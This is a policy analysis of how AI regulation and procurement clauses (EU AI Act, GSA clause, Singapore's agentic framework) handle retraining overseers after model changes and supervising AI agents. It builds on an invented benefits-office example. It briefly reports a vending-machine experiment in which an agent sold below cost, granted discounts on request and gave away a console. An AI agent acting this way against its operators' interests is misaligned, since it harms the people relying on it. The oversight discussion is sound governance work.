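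The deployer is responsible for turning that information into training. Article 26 will require the overseers of a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training, and people who know only the old model's mistakes may no longer meet that requirement. The Act gives no deadline for updating them, and a deployer could argue, often correctly, that a good overseer can adapt to a small change by reading a page of notes. The developer may have to help after a larger change, because its duty to manage risks lasts as long as the system exists and includes training deployers where appropriate.

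Those duties are not yet binding, but Article 4 is. An employer that ran one AI course in 2025 has taken a measure to support literacy, but it will struggle to show that the course took account of a tool it bought in 2027. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to give the operators of high-impact AI adequate training, and training on a model that has since been retired is unlikely to be adequate. Velasco and colleagues propose a clearer rule in their policy brief, that overseers' competence should be reviewed whenever the system changes. An employer can adopt this rule before a regulator requires it.

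### Notice and trial periods in the GSA clause

Paragraph (h) of GSA's March 2026 draft was much more specific. Before replacing a model, a contractor had to make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for a minimum period. The contractor also had to report any change that made the outputs less accurate or weakened the safeguards.

*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June revision kept these rules and also required each notice to describe the change, its drawbacks, how the contractor had evaluated it, and any way of reversing it. A trainer could build a lesson from that information. Legal 500 sets out the deadlines in the final clause, and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the clause's trial periods.

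| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned change of model | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Trying the successor beside the old model, with reasonable efforts | At least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | A minimum evaluation period | At least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one |
| Change that makes outputs worse or weakens safeguards | Notice within seven days of identifying it | The same | The same |
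| Emergency change | No separate rule | Prompt notice, then a description of possible fixes | A separate rule |

These periods depend partly on firms that have no contract with the agency. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (CGP), a contractors' association, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a contractor often learns of a change only if the model's developer publishes release notes. It asked GSA to require notice only of changes that the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover.

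The final clause partly meets that objection. If a third party decides to retire a model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the notice it receives, and must make its best efforts to provide access to the successor. In a recent example given by Zava, the AI company Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor that took the full five business days would have told its agency on 7 October, giving it 54 days' notice.

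An agency has less protection when a model's behaviour changes but its name stays the same. The seven-day deadline starts when the contractor identifies the problem, so staff may already have worked with worse outputs for weeks. A contractor that rarely tests the system may never identify the problem.

The agency can look for such changes itself, because the final clause lets it run automated tests on the system its staff use. Zava advises private buyers to negotiate a similar right and to prepare their own test cases, because an evaluation window is of little use without them. Both drafts would have let the government keep its test cases secret, so that a contractor couldn't tune the system to pass them.

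All these notices go to the contracting officer, the official who manages the purchase. The clause does not require that officer to forward them to the people who use the outputs, or require the agency to train those people. An agency therefore needs an internal rule that names who receives the notice next and who decides whether staff need practice. According to FedScoop, the final clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. An agency could now suspend a model that works well if its staff are not ready for it.

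### A new model at the benefits office

Suppose the firm that supplies the language model for the invented benefits tool announces that it will retire the model in 61 days. The software company spends 31 days choosing and adapting a successor, then gives the benefits office 30 days' notice. The office can at least try the new version straight away.

In the first week, the consultancy runs 1,000 closed claims through both versions. The old one flags 100 claims and the new one flags 150, with 70 on both lists. The new version therefore flags 80 claims that the old one let through and no longer flags 30 others.

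The office knows how these claims turned out, so it can see which kinds of mistake have changed. The new version reads extra paydays correctly but treats one-off receipts, such as a returned rent deposit, as hidden earnings. A reviewer who has learned to check the payslips would find no trace of the money there and might well conclude that the claimant was hiding it. The payslip check, which used to catch wrong flags, now makes some of them look right. Reviewers need to look at the bank statement and ask where the money came from.

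The change would also increase a reviewer's workload from 90 flags a day to 135, above the limit of 105. The consultancy can raise the score above which the tool flags a claim, but it then has to run the closed claims again to find out how much fraud the tool would miss.

Teaching takes up most of the last two weeks. If each reviewer practises on 20 claims and is then tested on 40 planted ones, at four minutes a claim, the training takes four hours each, or 80 hours for the whole team, while ordinary claims keep arriving. If the software company had called the new model a minor version and given 15 days' notice, the office would have finished preparing at about the time the new model went live, with no time left to teach anyone.

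| What to retest or reteach | Who does it | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| The new model's errors | The software company in its own tests; the consultancy on the office's closed claims | Reviewers look for the old fault and miss the new one |
| The score that triggers a flag | The consultancy tests it; the office decides | Each reviewer gets 30 claims a day more than they can check |
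| The screen, including any warning lights | The software company, with a few reviewers | A light may stay green on the new kind of wrong flag |
| The written procedure | The team leader, using the new list of known errors | Reviewers stop payments over returned deposits |
| Practice on the new errors | The office runs it; the software company suggests cases | The notice stays in the purchasing team's inbox |
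| Assessment | The office, with fresh planted claims | The files describe reviewers' skill with a tool nobody uses any more |

The office cannot keep the old version until its reviewers are ready, because the model firm will switch the old model off. If they are not ready by day 30, the office should stop acting on the tool's flags and have reviewers check claims without it, which they can do only if they still know how.

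Today, probably no rule expressly requires an office to do this retraining. But if a family sued over a stopped payment, the software company's notice would be strong evidence that the office knew the tool had changed and taught nobody. Without a notice, the office would have a better excuse, but that excuse would be weaker if the office had never tested the tool itself.

Replacing a whole model is more likely to count as a significant change than refitting it. Depending on when the replacement happens, it could therefore also bring the tool under the AI Act's high-risk rules and the EU's new product liability rules.

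Four hours of retraining for every update would be excessive. The office can instead rerun its closed claims through each updated system and compare the wrong flags with the previous version's. A short note to reviewers is enough if the errors are of the same kind as before, but reviewers need practice if a new kind appears. US regulators similarly match pilots' training to the difference between two aircraft. The version number is a poor guide to how much retraining is needed, because the developer chooses it, and an update that looks minor across all its customers could badly affect one office's claimants.

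### Why agents are hard to supervise

Suppose the software company's next product is an agent that asks claimants for documents, compares their replies with the office's records, writes to them about discrepancies and stops payments. If the agent took 12 steps per claim and a reviewer had to approve every step for 105 claims, the reviewer would have to make 1,260 approvals in 420 working minutes, or one every 20 seconds. The reviewer would either lose the time the agent was meant to save or approve steps without reading them.

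Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that checking overall patterns does not solve the problem either. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email, with dozens of items an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the agent's purpose, but a periodic summary could hide the one reply that gave a journalist unpublished results. Some harms also build up over many small steps and become visible only afterwards.

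Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act is a poor fit for AI agents. They say it tacitly assumes that developers can define a system's limits before deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each organisation in the chain has a clear role. They also consider its approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that just sorts a company's email might therefore trigger only the literacy duty for the staff who supervise it.

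Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. A later version with newer models and better oversight tools did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same set-up then lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. Current models might well run the machine competently, but the experiment matters for supervision because controls that worked with one group of users failed with another, and a developer testing on its own premises would not have found this out.

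The Act's defenders reasonably reply that Article 14 requires only that people can oversee the system and stop it, not that they approve every step. But a stop button is useful only if the overseer can follow the agent well enough to know when to press it, and soon enough to make a difference. If the benefits agent sends forty wrong letters in a minute, a reviewer who notices the next morning can prevent only further letters.

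### Setting limits before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the oversight to before the agent starts. The person or organisation using the agent writes down the rules, limits and values it must follow, and the conditions under which it must hand over to a person. After the agent has run, people inspect its logs and stated reasons, and revise the rules for the next round.

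The proposal borrows from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. As machines do more by themselves, monitoring becomes less practical, so supervisors have to put more effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. Baum and colleagues would keep live intervention, with the conditions for handing over determining when it happens.

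Written rules matter more for an agent than for a new employee. A trainee at the benefits office learns from colleagues not to ring a claimant's employer, because the call could reveal that the person is on benefits. An agent may make that call unless a written rule forbids it. The office could let the agent read payslips and request missing documents, but forbid it to contact employers or stop a payment. It could also require the agent to hand over any claim with conflicting documents to staff, and to pause if it sends more than a set number of letters in an hour.

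The deployer has much more to do when the system acts on its own. Only the deployer can decide which mistakes are serious enough to need a person, and its managers have to turn that policy into precise rules. Managers therefore need training as much as reviewers do, although training plans rarely include them. Reviewers need to learn how to read a log, recognise when the agent should have handed over to a person, and trace a mistake back through several steps.

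The developer still has to supply a complete list of the actions the agent can take, limits the agent cannot exceed, and logs that a reviewer can understand. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final GSA clause covers agentic systems, so US agencies can already ask for some of this. MeriTalk reports that the clause requires a summary of recorded steps, which must also be available in an audit trail. According to Zava, if the product lacks a required feature when the agency buys it, the contractor may develop that feature on a best-effort basis and offer an interim solution. An agency should therefore read a summary the system has produced before its staff depend on one.

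Baum and colleagues also sort failures into four kinds, which point to different people. At the benefits office, they could be divided like this:

| Kind of failure | What it might look like | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The office never forbade the agent to contact employers | The office |
| Translation | The consultancy entered the limit on letters per hour as a limit per minute | The consultancy |
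| Compliance | The agent stopped a payment despite the rule | The software company |
| Inspection | Nobody read the logs for a month | The office |

Baum and colleagues would go further and hold an agent's user answerable for what the agent does, even when the user is not at fault, because the user had the chance to take precautions. They mean moral answerability, such as owing people an explanation, not a legal duty to pay. The principle would suit the benefits office, which can explain its rules to a family, but would be unfair to a reviewer who had no say in them.

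Their proposal is a philosophical argument, and nobody has shown that it prevents more harm than live supervision. Its weakness is that people cannot write rules for problems they have not foreseen. An office that forgot about returned deposits would write rules that let the agent treat them as income. A tidy rulebook might also make managers more confident than they should be, a danger Baum and colleagues recognise as an illusion of control. Testing the agent on closed claims before it handles live ones would expose some of the missing rules, and closely inspecting its first few hundred live cases would expose more.

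### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which oversees digital industries, published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers in advance, decide which actions need a person's approval, such as irreversible payments or deletions, and check whether that approval still works over time.

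The framework also makes end users partly responsible. Organisations should tell people who merely deal with an agent, such as customers, what it can do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who use agents in their own work should also receive training, including on the ways agents commonly fail. The framework is right that the deployer should train its staff before expecting them to use the agent responsibly.

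It also warns that employees may lose basic skills when agents take over routine tasks, and recommends training to preserve them. At the benefits office, new reviewers learn what an honest payslip looks like by reading hundreds of ordinary ones. If an agent reads them all and passes on only the difficult claims, later reviewers will have to judge those claims without that experience. The office could set aside some ordinary claims for new reviewers to decide without the agent, then compare their decisions with the agent's.
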